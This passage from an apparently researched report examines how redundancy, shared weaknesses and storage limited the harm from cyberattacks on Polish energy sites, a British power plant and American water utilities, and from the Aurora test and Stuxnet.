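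In this attack, having different passwords protected equipment better than having different manufacturers. The farms had remote terminal units from two manufacturers, with different software, but the attackers ruined both kinds because both had default passwords. The display computers were more alike, but some had a different administrator password. The attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left those computers undamaged. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, from American agencies, likewise calls default passwords a weakness "not limited to specific vendors".

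The attackers' crude automation also limited the damage. When an attempt on one device failed, they did not try the devices after it in that part of the network. One device with a good password may therefore have protected those after it, though a more patient attacker would have skipped it and tried the next.

Small generators are likely to have this problem in other countries too. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes them as numerous, built on tight budgets and dependent on remote access. Many are too small for the security rules that apply to large power stations, and their standardised set-ups let an attacker repeat the same attack at other sites. The Polish farms were close to the row of the cost model where each extra site takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

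### Whether losing every farm would have caused a blackout

Polish officials disagreed about how serious the threat to the grid was. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said in January 2026 that Poland had come "very close to a blackout" (Antoniuk, *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*). Two days later Donald Tusk, the prime minister, said that the attack had never threatened the transmission networks (Polish government, *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure*, 2026). About two weeks after that, a CERT Polska report concluded that the grid would have stayed stable "during the period in question" even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

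In July 2026 the British government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger of the two heat plants, so someone may have confused heat with electricity. CERT Polska's conclusion deserves the most weight because it is based on an analysis of the grid, but it covers only the conditions of that winter week.

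A rough calculation shows what it depends on. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the affected capacity as about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 megawatts (MW), roughly 5% of Poland's output. Spread over 30 sites, that is 40 MW each. The average is approximate, since the total may include the heat plants. If n farms stop at once while producing a fraction f of their capacity, the grid loses

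n × 40 MW × f.

Call the reserve R, meaning the spare generation that operators can bring in quickly, including help from neighbouring countries. The reserve runs out when the number of farms reaches

n = R ÷ (40 MW × f).

The reserves in the table are illustrative, not Polish figures.

| Reserve (R) | Farms at full output | Farms at half output | Farms at a quarter of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 25 | 50 | 100 |
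| 2,000 MW | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 3,000 MW | 75 | 150 | 300 |

Losing all 30 farms could have used up a reserve of 1,000 MW only if together they had been running at about 83% of full output or more. Solar farms produce very little in late December, while wind farms may produce a lot in stormy weather. CERT Polska's finding implies that the reserve was larger than the farms' output that day, which was at most about 1,200 MW. Some grids prepare for a sudden loss of that size under the N-1 rule, because a single large nuclear reactor produces about as much.

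Poland's electricity production reached a record 30 GW on 14 January 2026, two weeks after the attack. The farms' full capacity was equal to 4% of that. On a mild night with half the demand, it would have been 8%, and fewer other power stations would have been running to make up for losing it.

Timing matters too, because operators start other power stations as they use up the reserve. Losing all 30 farms within a minute would remove 1,200 MW at once, while losing them one by one over six hours would remove 200 MW an hour, which is much easier to replace. To exhaust a larger reserve, an attacker would have to stop 75 or more farms at about the same moment. The difficulty depends mostly on how many farms share the same weaknesses, which is probably well above 30 if password reuse is as common as CERT Polska suggests.

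Simulations show that the effect of an attack depends on the farms' share of the grid's power. *GRID-MRI* (2026) describes attacks modelled on the Polish one, on a standard test grid where nine solar plants supply 14.5% of the power. The attacks affect one plant (190 MW), six plants (1,115 MW) or all nine (1,540 MW), with demand 25% above normal to represent a cold spell. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) describes a very similar test, in which the grid's frequency settled after an attack on one plant but became unstable in both larger attacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) similarly reports that generators fell out of step after an attack on several sites. The three papers describe their set-ups in nearly the same words, so they probably count as one piece of evidence.

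The six plants in *GRID-MRI* produce almost as many megawatts as the Polish farms could, but they supply about a tenth of the test grid's power, twice the Polish share. The simulations are therefore consistent with CERT Polska's finding. They suggest that the same attack could be dangerous in a smaller country, or in Poland once it depends more on wind and solar power.

Voltage and line capacity are limits too, not just the reserve. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found 66,379 solar devices worldwide that anyone could reach over the internet, at least 11,826 of them with known security flaws. They then used a realistic model of the grid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu to calculate the worst an attacker could do with the exposed and vulnerable devices there, which control 41.1 MW of solar power. In that case, the voltage fell more than 10% below normal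 at 18 of the model's 37 connection points, and 6 of its 89 lines were overloaded. Such conditions can damage motors and transformers, or lead protective devices to disconnect customers.

One average Polish farm has about the same capacity as all those Hawaiian devices combined. Solar equipment can do more harm than its size suggests because its electronics also control reactive power, which supports nearby voltage and is hard to supply from distant generators. The Hawaiian result is an upper bound because it assumes the attacker picks the most harmful setting for every device. Oahu is also an island that cannot import power from neighbours. Still, a country with plenty of reserve power could have an outage in one district if the voltage there collapsed.

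### The large heat plant

The larger heat plant is a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. It generates electricity and pipes the leftover heat to homes. Intruders were in its network as early as March 2025. They stole data and passwords and took a particular interest in the industrial controls. CERT Polska thinks, but is not certain, that they were the same people who attacked in December.

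On 29 December the attackers launched a program that destroys files. The plant's antivirus software didn't recognise it, but a second security tool had placed decoy files and raised the alarm when the program began to change them. The tool stopped the destruction on more than 100 computers where the program was already running. The attackers tried again the same day with a modified version and overwrote parts of some server disks, but this attempt also failed and the plant kept supplying heat.

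Detection saved the plant, and spare capacity would have been a poor substitute. A grid that loses a power station can draw on others hundreds of kilometres away, but a city's heating network cannot import heat from another city. If every customer had lost heat for a day, the loss would have been about 12 million person-hours, counting one person per customer. Losing the computers might not have cut off the heat, because the program erased files and did not act directly on the boilers or turbines, and staff might have kept them running by hand.

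Uniformity helped the defenders here because the same security tool was on all those computers and could stop the program on each one. The farms shared a weak password, and that uniformity helped the attackers.

A manufacturing company, apparently an opportunistic target, also came under attack that day. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the file-destroying program used there. That part was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only some of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

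### The smaller heat plant and the shared mobile network

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed an attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The plant is the only site where the attackers are known to have interrupted a physical process. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December they stopped several of its PLCs and locked them with new passwords. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, and the plant stopped producing heat and power together.

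According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the staff began the repair about half an hour later by resetting the PLCs to their factory settings and reloading saved copies of the programs. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity. The attackers were in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to stop the PLCs again. They had also tried and failed to get into some of the plant's motor controls, probably because they hadn't studied the controls closely enough.

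The plant had staff on site and backups available, and the unstaffed farms had neither. If an attack hit thirty unstaffed farms, they might all have to wait for the same few service companies, whereas thirty staffed plants would each have their own crew to respond.

The plant's staff did not realise it had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so they blamed an engineer's mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. After more than three months, it traced the intrusion to a wind farm whose only connection to the plant was a mobile network.

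This was a private mobile network, which grid operators use to communicate with remote equipment. Its SIM cards connect devices to a closed network instead of the public internet, so companies tend to treat it as safe. Devices on it normally need to communicate only with the grid operator, but the settings allowed any device to contact any other. The attackers entered through a router at the wind farm and found a device at the heat plant that still had its default password. From there they reached the plant's controls, which they studied in the days before the attack.

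The distribution operator required the farms to communicate with it through a restricted type of connection, which made it harder for an intruder at a farm to get into the operator's own systems. No similar rule protected the farms and plants from one another. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* describes them as having no direct relationship beyond the shared network. They had different owners, did different work and looked independent, so an engineer estimating common-cause failures could hardly have allowed for the link between them. CERT Polska found that settings allowing devices on a shared network to contact each other were common in Poland, and believes they are widespread abroad. It recommends blocking this contact and trusting such networks no more than the internet.

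The investigators could reconstruct the route only because one router ran older software that kept its records after the attackers reset it. Without those records and the other attacks on the same day, they might still attribute the shutdown to a contractor's mistake. The public record of cyberattacks on infrastructure is therefore probably missing some small attacks. It is less likely to be missing large ones, since a blackout affecting a million people would get a thorough investigation.

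### Which Russian agency was responsible

Specialists disagree about who carried out the attack. The Slovak security firm ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of another group, known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) links that group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the file-destroying program and Sandworm's earlier tools, but thought it too slight to identify the attacker.

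Britain and the European Union blamed Center 16 in July 2026, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. Both attributions could be partly right. In January 2026, the Ukrainian news site European Pravda, citing Reuters, reported that ESET had said other groups may have carried out other parts of the operation.

Whether Sandworm or Berserk Bear carried out the attack matters for the theory that capable states have mostly held back. Sandworm has attacked power grids since 2015, so another attempt would be nothing new. Berserk Bear was known for quietly spying on energy companies, and CERT Polska calls this the first destructive act publicly attributed to it. If Berserk Bear was responsible, it had earlier refrained from sabotage at least partly by choice, and other intruders who now seem to be only watching could also turn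 to sabotage later.

### A small British power plant, July 2026

The Polish farms lost their communications but kept generating, whereas a cyberattack in July 2026 stopped a British power plant from generating for four days. The British press linked the attack to Iran. The government has not named the plant, and the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that the incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The Israeli news site Ynet, drawing on The Telegraph, quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". No customers lost power.

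This is the clearest example of redundancy limiting the effect of an attack on a generator. The attackers succeeded completely at the plant and kept it offline for longer than any of the Ukrainian blackouts lasted, but they had no noticeable effect on the country's supply. It was also an easy test of redundancy, because it involved only one small plant.

The source added that the plant was far too small for the law to require its owner to report a cyberattack. That makes sense for one plant, but thirty 40 MW plants together have the capacity of a large power station, and each might fall below the threshold. Dan Bird of the security firm Horizon3.ai warned that the next attack could hit several small operators at once.

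James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, asked how closely the plant was connected to the rest of the grid and whether the attackers could have moved on to other sites. He noted that nobody had released any information about how they got in. CERT Polska took more than three months to answer that question for the smaller Polish heat plant, where the outage was much shorter.

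## American water utilities, July 2026

At the end of July 2026, attackers broke into control equipment at dozens of American water utilities, including more than 30 in Minnesota within two days. Some places lost water pressure and many crews had to work by hand, but most customers kept their water and no utility reported contamination. When a cyberattack stopped a small British power plant the same month, no customer noticed because other generators on the grid made up for it. A town usually has no such backup if its water plant stops.

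### Fifty thousand separate systems

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year, according to an Environmental Protection Agency figure cited in Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reports a total of about 151,000, which includes systems that supply places such as schools and campsites.

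Most American water utilities have their own wells or river intake, treatment plant and pipes. Some neighbouring utilities share a connecting pipe for emergencies, but there is no national water grid because water is heavy and expensive to move. A town of 1,700 people uses perhaps 500 tonnes a day, and could bring that in for a while with about 17 large tanker trucks a day. A utility serving 250,000 people would need about 2,500 trucks a day.

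American water utilities are spread out geographically, but if one town's plant stops, the next town can rarely replace it, so customers have no protection like the N-1 rule. The separation does prevent cascading failures, since a failing plant cannot overload another that shares no pipes with it. The harm from an attack on many utilities is therefore roughly the sum of the harm at each one, and it depends heavily on their size. A day without water in thirty towns of 1,700 people would total about 1.2 million person-hours of lost service, compared with 6 million for one utility serving 250,000 people.

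### Aliquippa and the warnings of 2026

In November 2023, attackers got into the controller of a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships. The controller still had its factory password. The attackers put an anti-Israel message on its screen, and the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. American agencies blamed CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make across the country, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems, according to Hammer.

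Two months later, a different group made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in Muleshoe, Texas. Its members, whom researchers have linked to Russia's Sandworm, had guessed the password to a control screen that a vendor ran for the town.

In April 2026, about five weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, federal agencies issued a joint warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026). Hackers affiliated with Iran had disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the water, energy and local government sectors, and a few victims had lost money or had to interrupt operations. On 22 July the agencies added a more worrying case from one site, where attackers had altered a PLC's program so that it kept doing its job but ignored the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

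The Minnesota attacks began four days later. Few small utilities had probably acted on the update by then, and many may never have seen it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, only about 420 water plants belong to WaterISAC, the sector's centre for sharing warnings. In 2023 the EPA tried to require cybersecurity audits of utilities, but it dropped the plan after industry groups and three states sued.

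### What the attacks did

The attackers struck about 30 Minnesota water systems on the night of Sunday 26 July and the following morning, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*. They looked for PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet, often with weak passwords or none, and changed the settings to lock the operators out. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment connected to those PLCs or, in some cases, control it.

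The effects varied a great deal from place to place:

| Utility | People served | What stopped working | What customers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | about 1,700 | the well and treatment plant | a request to save water for a few hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | about 80,000 | links to water and sewer equipment | no change in water service |
| Clayton County, Georgia | more than 250,000 | some pumping stations | low pressure or no water in parts of the county for hours, and a boil-water notice |
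| Columbus, Georgia | more than 260,000 | not disclosed | no change in water service |

The Clayton County case is the most serious of these, and the utility has been unclear about its cause. Officials told WSB-TV that the attack had affected PLCs (*Attacks on water supply*), but the utility's spokeswoman said she could not confirm this until investigators reported (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*).

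A loss of pressure is a health risk. Water pipes leak, and high pressure keeps the leaks running outwards. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in, so utilities tell customers to boil their water until tests show it is safe. That protection relies on customers hearing the message. One Clayton County resident told WSB-TV that she had ignored the notice because she thought it applied to Forest Park, a city in the county.

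Elsewhere the effects included flooding, according to a 30 July notice from the FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The notice does not give the location or extent of the floods, so it is unclear whether they did physical damage. On the same day CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations" but did not say how long crews had been working by hand.

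The FBI and EPA had reports of attacks from at least seven states by 30 July, and ABC News later counted twelve. Nine systems in Michigan reported attacks, and all kept operating safely, according to WTOP News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes an August statement from CISA that it had seen malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector during July. That total includes systems that attackers targeted without doing harm. Even if each one belonged to a different community water system, that would be about 0.2% of the country's 50,000.

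### Who was responsible

Iran is the most likely culprit, but the American government has not formally blamed it for the July attacks. Intelligence agencies reached a preliminary view that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to Straight Arrow's *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water*. Investigators noted that the attackers had not demanded a ransom, which made ordinary criminals less likely. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota officials, without offering evidence.

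*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) cites an unnamed cybersecurity expert who said intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard. Neither Iran nor CyberAv3ngers has claimed them. Lyngaas reported that officials were wary of a false flag, in which another attacker imitates Iran. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, treats the attacks as Iranian and months in the making. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in written testimony that Iran and its supporters had attacked American infrastructure since the war began. He described most of the incidents as limited local disruptions, according to UA.News' *US Homeland Security Secretary says Iran carried out cyberattacks on infrastructure*.

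The technical evidence fits Iranian involvement less neatly. The FBI and EPA notice lists different PLC models from the warning about Iranian hackers a week earlier, although Rockwell Automation made some of both. The method was also cruder, since most of the July attackers locked operators out instead of rewriting programs. An Iranian group in a hurry might have carried out these attacks, but so might many others.

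Judging how well the sector held up depends more on the attackers' aim than on their nationality. Minnesota's state police wrote in a memo, which Lyngaas obtained, that the attackers probably wanted to cause a loss of pressure that could contaminate the water. If that is right, they reached dozens of utilities but did very little of the harm they intended. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, instead told McLaughlin that it looked like "a shot across the bow". If the attackers only wanted to send a warning, they had no reason to do more, and the small harm is weaker evidence of resilience. The method does not show which aim they had, because locking people out of a PLC can stop a pump in one town and blank a screen in another, and the attackers probably did not know which to expect.

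### Why one method worked at so many utilities

The utilities had different owners, water sources and staff, but many had bought the same small controllers. Joshua Corman, who runs a nonprofit that helps utilities prepare for cyberattacks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "We only have one internet and it's the same equipment for all these victims."

Contractors made the utilities even more alike. A small town rarely employs anyone who can program a PLC, so it hires an outside firm, called an integrator, to install the controls and often a mobile modem for remote access. The firm is likely to set up its next customer the same way. The FBI and EPA found similar network set-ups from outside suppliers at several victims, which may have let the attackers "multiply successes". In reliability engineering terms, the integrator is a coupling factor, much as reused passwords were at the Polish wind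 and solar farms.

CISA found that even well-run utilities could be exposed, because their operators, vendors or integrators had installed modems without documenting them. Routine security checks may not find these modems.

Contractors might also explain why Minnesota had so many victims. The state has less than 2% of the American population but 30-odd of the roughly 100 attacked systems that CISA counted nationally. A regional integrator with many customers in the state could produce such a cluster, but so could Minnesota's quick response, which may have uncovered attacks that other states missed. A list of the victims' integrators would show which explanation is right, but no agency has published one.

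When towns rely on the same contractor, recovery can also be slower, because many of them may need its help at once. In *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), WaterISAC advised utilities that they might need their integrator's help to restore a PLC, and that the integrator should not hold the only copy of the PLC's program.

Some operators had protected themselves by staying offline. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his plant because keeping it updated and secure would cost too much. A nationwide campaign like the one in July cannot reach a plant like his, so the total number of utilities is a poor guide to how many an attacker could disrupt.

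### Why the harm stayed local

In Braham, the town's water tower gave the crew time to fix the problem. A water tower keeps up the pressure when the pumps stop because gravity pushes its water down into the pipes. Braham's usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. The mayor said that the crew isolated the PLC, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. According to McLaughlin, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. On either account, two days' supply is more than twenty times what the town needed during the repair.

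When hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant, the town's water tower prevented a loss of about 3,400 person-hours of water service (1,700 people for two hours) and kept the pressure high enough to keep groundwater out of the pipes. The tower would have run dry in two days if the crew had not been able to restart the plant, but Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, credited only the tower.

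Storage explains much of the difference between Braham and the Ukrainian blackouts. Power grids store little electricity close to their customers, so Ukrainian homes lost power as soon as the attackers opened the breakers. A water utility with a full tank can keep serving every customer for a while after its whole plant shuts down. The reserve is smaller on a hot day or after a big fire. Even with a full tank, places that depend directly on a pump lose pressure soon after it stops, which is probably what happened in parts of Clayton County.

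Lift stations pump sewage uphill towards the treatment plant. When one stops, its holding tank fills until it overflows or sewage backs up into buildings. Plymouth's crews had to run 14 lift stations and two water towers by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also used manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

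The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each utility depended on the model of PLC, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. If a utility loses a PLC that only reports the level in a tank, someone has to drive out and look, but if it loses the one that runs its only well, the town starts using up its stored water. The attackers used the same method in each town, apparently without having studied the local engineering that determined its effect.

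John Gallagher, of the security firm Viakoo, said in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) that successful attacks on small utilities did not add up to a broad public threat, because water infrastructure is so spread out and varied. The July campaign supports his view that the harm is limited, but the break-ins showed that the utilities were much less varied than their number suggests.

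### What would have to fail for the harm to last weeks

If 100 utilities, each serving 10,000 people, could not supply safe water for two weeks, the loss would be 336 million person-hours, roughly a hundred times the higher estimate for the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The July attackers targeted about 100 systems but did far less harm because the towns recovered in hours or days. For the loss to last weeks, several things that worked in July would have to fail in many towns at once.

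Staff would probably run short first. Concord, New Hampshire, has less than half the staff it would need to run its treatment plant offline, according to its superintendent in New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). If employees who normally work 40 hours a week had to cover the whole gap, each would work more than 80. A crew can do that for a few days, but exhausted people make mistakes with chemicals and pumps. A town can borrow workers from its neighbours, as utilities do after storms, unless the neighbours are in the same position.

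Contractors could become a bottleneck too. If an integrator had three technicians who could each restore two towns a day, 30 towns would take five days and 300 would take 50. Most towns would have to operate manually while they waited, which is tolerable only if they have the staff. Utilities that keep their own backups and know how to load them, as Braham did, can restore their systems without waiting for a contractor.

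Spare controllers mattered little in July because the attackers locked the PLCs without breaking them, and Rockwell published instructions for regaining access to one of the models. Replacing the PLCs would have taken longer. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to plan ahead for hardware that the manufacturer no longer sells or updates, since a town that needs a discontinued PLC has to find an old one or have its program rewritten for a newer model. If many towns needed the same discontinued model in the same week, they would compete for a small stock.

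Broken pumps and burst mains take even longer to fix. Corman told New Hampshire Bulletin that tampering with pumps or pressure could cause both. He recommends mechanical protection, such as a valve that prevents sudden pressure changes or an on-site timer that stops equipment from switching on and off too quickly. Attackers cannot change these devices over a network, so they work even against someone with full control of the PLC. Corman says they can cost less than cybersecurity.

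Chemicals are a smaller worry. A plant keeps a stock of disinfectant, and staff can measure it out by hand if they test the water as they go. An attack on PLCs does not stop deliveries, so a shortage would require a separate failure at the suppliers.

The July operators knew something was wrong because the attackers had locked them out. In the case described in the FBI's updated warning, however, the altered program had disabled alarms, so operators could have gone on working as though the process were safe. During the July campaign, at least one organisation found unexplained changes to the PLC programs at several of its sites. Stored water and spare crews are little use until someone notices the problem. Gauges read on site, laboratory tests of the water and regular comparisons of each program with a trusted copy help staff notice it, because these checks don't depend on what the PLC reports.

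Some people would suffer long before two weeks were up. Corman estimates that a hospital can function without water for two to four hours. In an exercise at Dartmouth College that simulated the loss of water to two New Hampshire towns, doctors and emergency workers had to consider which patients to turn away and whether dialysis centres or nursing homes should get the remaining supply. The number of person-hours lost would barely reflect the difference between a hospital without water and an office without water.

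Separate water systems most clearly share a dependence on electricity. Operators can switch a pump on by hand when its computer fails, but the pump still needs power, and a regional blackout would stop pumps in hundreds of towns that share no pipes, contractors or controllers. Towers like Braham's would supply water for about two days, and after that each town would depend on its generators and on fuel deliveries. A long blackout is therefore a more plausible way for many towns to lose safe water for weeks than another campaign against PLCs.

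## Stuxnet, Triton and other attacks on machines

The attackers who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in July 2026 broke very little, as far as anyone has reported, so most towns recovered within days. A town with a wrecked pump would have waited much longer. Engineers in Idaho showed in 2007 that software can do that kind of damage, and attackers have since destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran and refrigeration compressors in Israel. But such attacks are rare, and most have damaged machines at only one plant.

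### The Aurora generator test

The voltage on a power grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and conventional generators turn in step with it. Operators match a generator's timing to the grid's before connecting it. If they connect it out of step, the grid forces the heavy rotor into line almost instantly, and the jolt travels down the shaft into the engine or turbine driving the generator.

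In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, deliberately damaged a 27-ton diesel generator in a test known as Aurora. They opened the breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it out of step with the grid several times, according to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. The damage included 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and the coupling that joined it to the generator, according to the control-system engineer Joe Weiss in Control Global's *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment* (2025). The laboratory later scrapped the whole unit, according to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*.

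Sceptics suspected that the laboratory had made the test too easy. But according to Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora*, independent consultants had set up the usual protection and all of it was working, including the relay that checks whether a generator is in step. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents*, the test's designer says that the engineers used no malicious software and that the damage came before the existing relays could react. Relays normally tolerate small, brief disturbances so that they don't keep disconnecting healthy machines. These accounts come from people who think utilities underrate the danger, but nobody disputes that the test wrecked the engine.

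The test is much weaker evidence about the scale of damage an attacker could cause. The generator could produce at most 2.8 MW, so an attacker would have to wreck about 430 like it to match the capacity of the Polish wind and solar farms. The same physics applies to bigger machines, but an attacker would have to find and understand each one's breakers and protection.

The N-1 rule protects the grid when it first loses one large generator, but less well over the following year. Weiss expects equipment damaged in this way to be out of service for nine to 18 months or longer, and until it returns the grid has less spare capacity to cover another breakdown.

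The direct remedy is a device that detects when a generator is out of step with the grid and disconnects it. A patent from the laboratory's operator, *Method for protecting an electric generator*, describes one version. Weiss wrote in 2025 that security programmes for industrial equipment still generally ignored the problem. He counts the failed 2016 attack near Kyiv as an attempt to do the same kind of damage.

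Such a device also needs trustworthy measurements. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at a Canadian utility unknowingly connected a generator 180 degrees out of step with the grid, so that its voltage peaked just as the grid's reached its lowest point. A wiring error had inverted a reference signal shared by the equipment that connects the generator automatically, the dial that staff watch and the relay that should have blocked the connection, so all three were wrong. This was a common-cause failure, and an intruder who could falsify one shared measurement would get the same result.

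### Stuxnet and the spare centrifuges

At Natanz, Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so the gas has to pass through many. In 2009 Iran was using IR-1 centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades, with 18 cascades in each module.

Stuxnet, a program that most specialists attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the controllers that set the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. The controllers had no internet connection. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that staff may have unknowingly carried the program in on removable drives. Stuxnet acted only where it found a particular combination of equipment. There, it changed the speed of the motors for short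 periods, weeks apart, and switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, pieced together the damage from inspectors' reports. In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges installed. By February 2010 it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, and it replaced about 1,000 machines, or 11.5% of the total. Perhaps 10% of IR-1s break in an ordinary year, so Natanz seems to have lost about as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

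The evidence linking the centrifuge losses to Stuxnet is strong but circumstantial. The speeds written into the program match the IR-1 centrifuge's normal speed and roughly the speed at which its rotor would break apart. A batch of badly made parts could also explain the losses, but it would not easily explain why the machines ran for months before failing.

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed at the higher rate for months. This was partly because many of the centrifuges were spinning without uranium. The damaged module had 12 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009 and six in November. Six were still enriching in February, although Iran had disconnected 11 of the others.

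Iran expected centrifuges to break, so it had also built the plant to let crews replace them quickly. Albright and colleagues suspect that crews gave priority to the cascades that were enriching, which would have hidden some of the damage. The plant had 8,692 small machines doing the same job and a stock of spares close by. A plant with four large machines would not have had this redundancy to limit the damage.

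Iran's supply of spare centrifuges was limited. The Institute's follow-up report of February 2011, which the Iran Times quotes, estimated that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left between 2,000 and 5,000 in reserve. On those figures, Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve. The estimate was too low, since international inspectors counted about 18,000 installed IR-1s by late 2013. Still, a defender with fewer spares could not have absorbed many attacks like this one.

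### Competing estimates of the delay

Estimates of how far Stuxnet set Iran back range from nothing to two years. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said his experts had found the virus before it could harm any equipment, although President Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". The Institute's follow-up concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme during 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. It added that "destroying centrifuges through a cyber attack may be more difficult" than people commonly think.

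The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated Stuxnet had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was inconclusive and that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Iran's stockpile kept growing, but Iran may have planned to run many more machines by then. Outsiders don't know its plans, so their estimates of the delay can vary widely. Officials whose government had ordered the attack also had reason to rate it highly, just as Salehi had reason to play it down. The safest claim seems to be that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but not its production.

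Stuxnet took years to prepare. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version that secretly closed valves in six of a module's 18 cascades. This version was apparently active by late 2007, at least two years before the centrifuges broke in late 2009, and its designers must have studied the plant before that. They seem to have known which speed controllers Natanz used, something Iran had not told even the international inspectors.

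All that work went into attacking a single plant, and Stuxnet may not have affected all of it. Iran bought its speed controllers through smugglers and changed suppliers several times. Albright and colleagues suggest that the module that escaped obvious damage may have used a type of controller that Stuxnet ignored. If so, Iran benefited from diversity by accident, because sanctions prevented it from buying everything from one supplier. Natanz also had a safety system that quickly emptied the centrifuges of gas when something went wrong, and Stuxnet contained no code to block it.

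The damage stayed at 11.5% partly because the attackers were holding back. Their program could probably have destroyed far more machines at once, but the operators would then have known that something was wrong. The Institute thought the 2007 version could also damage many centrifuges without breaking enough to raise suspicion. Natanz is therefore good evidence that spare machines can absorb a slow, secret attack, but we can learn little from it about an attack meant to wreck everything in one night.

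### Triton and three processors that vote

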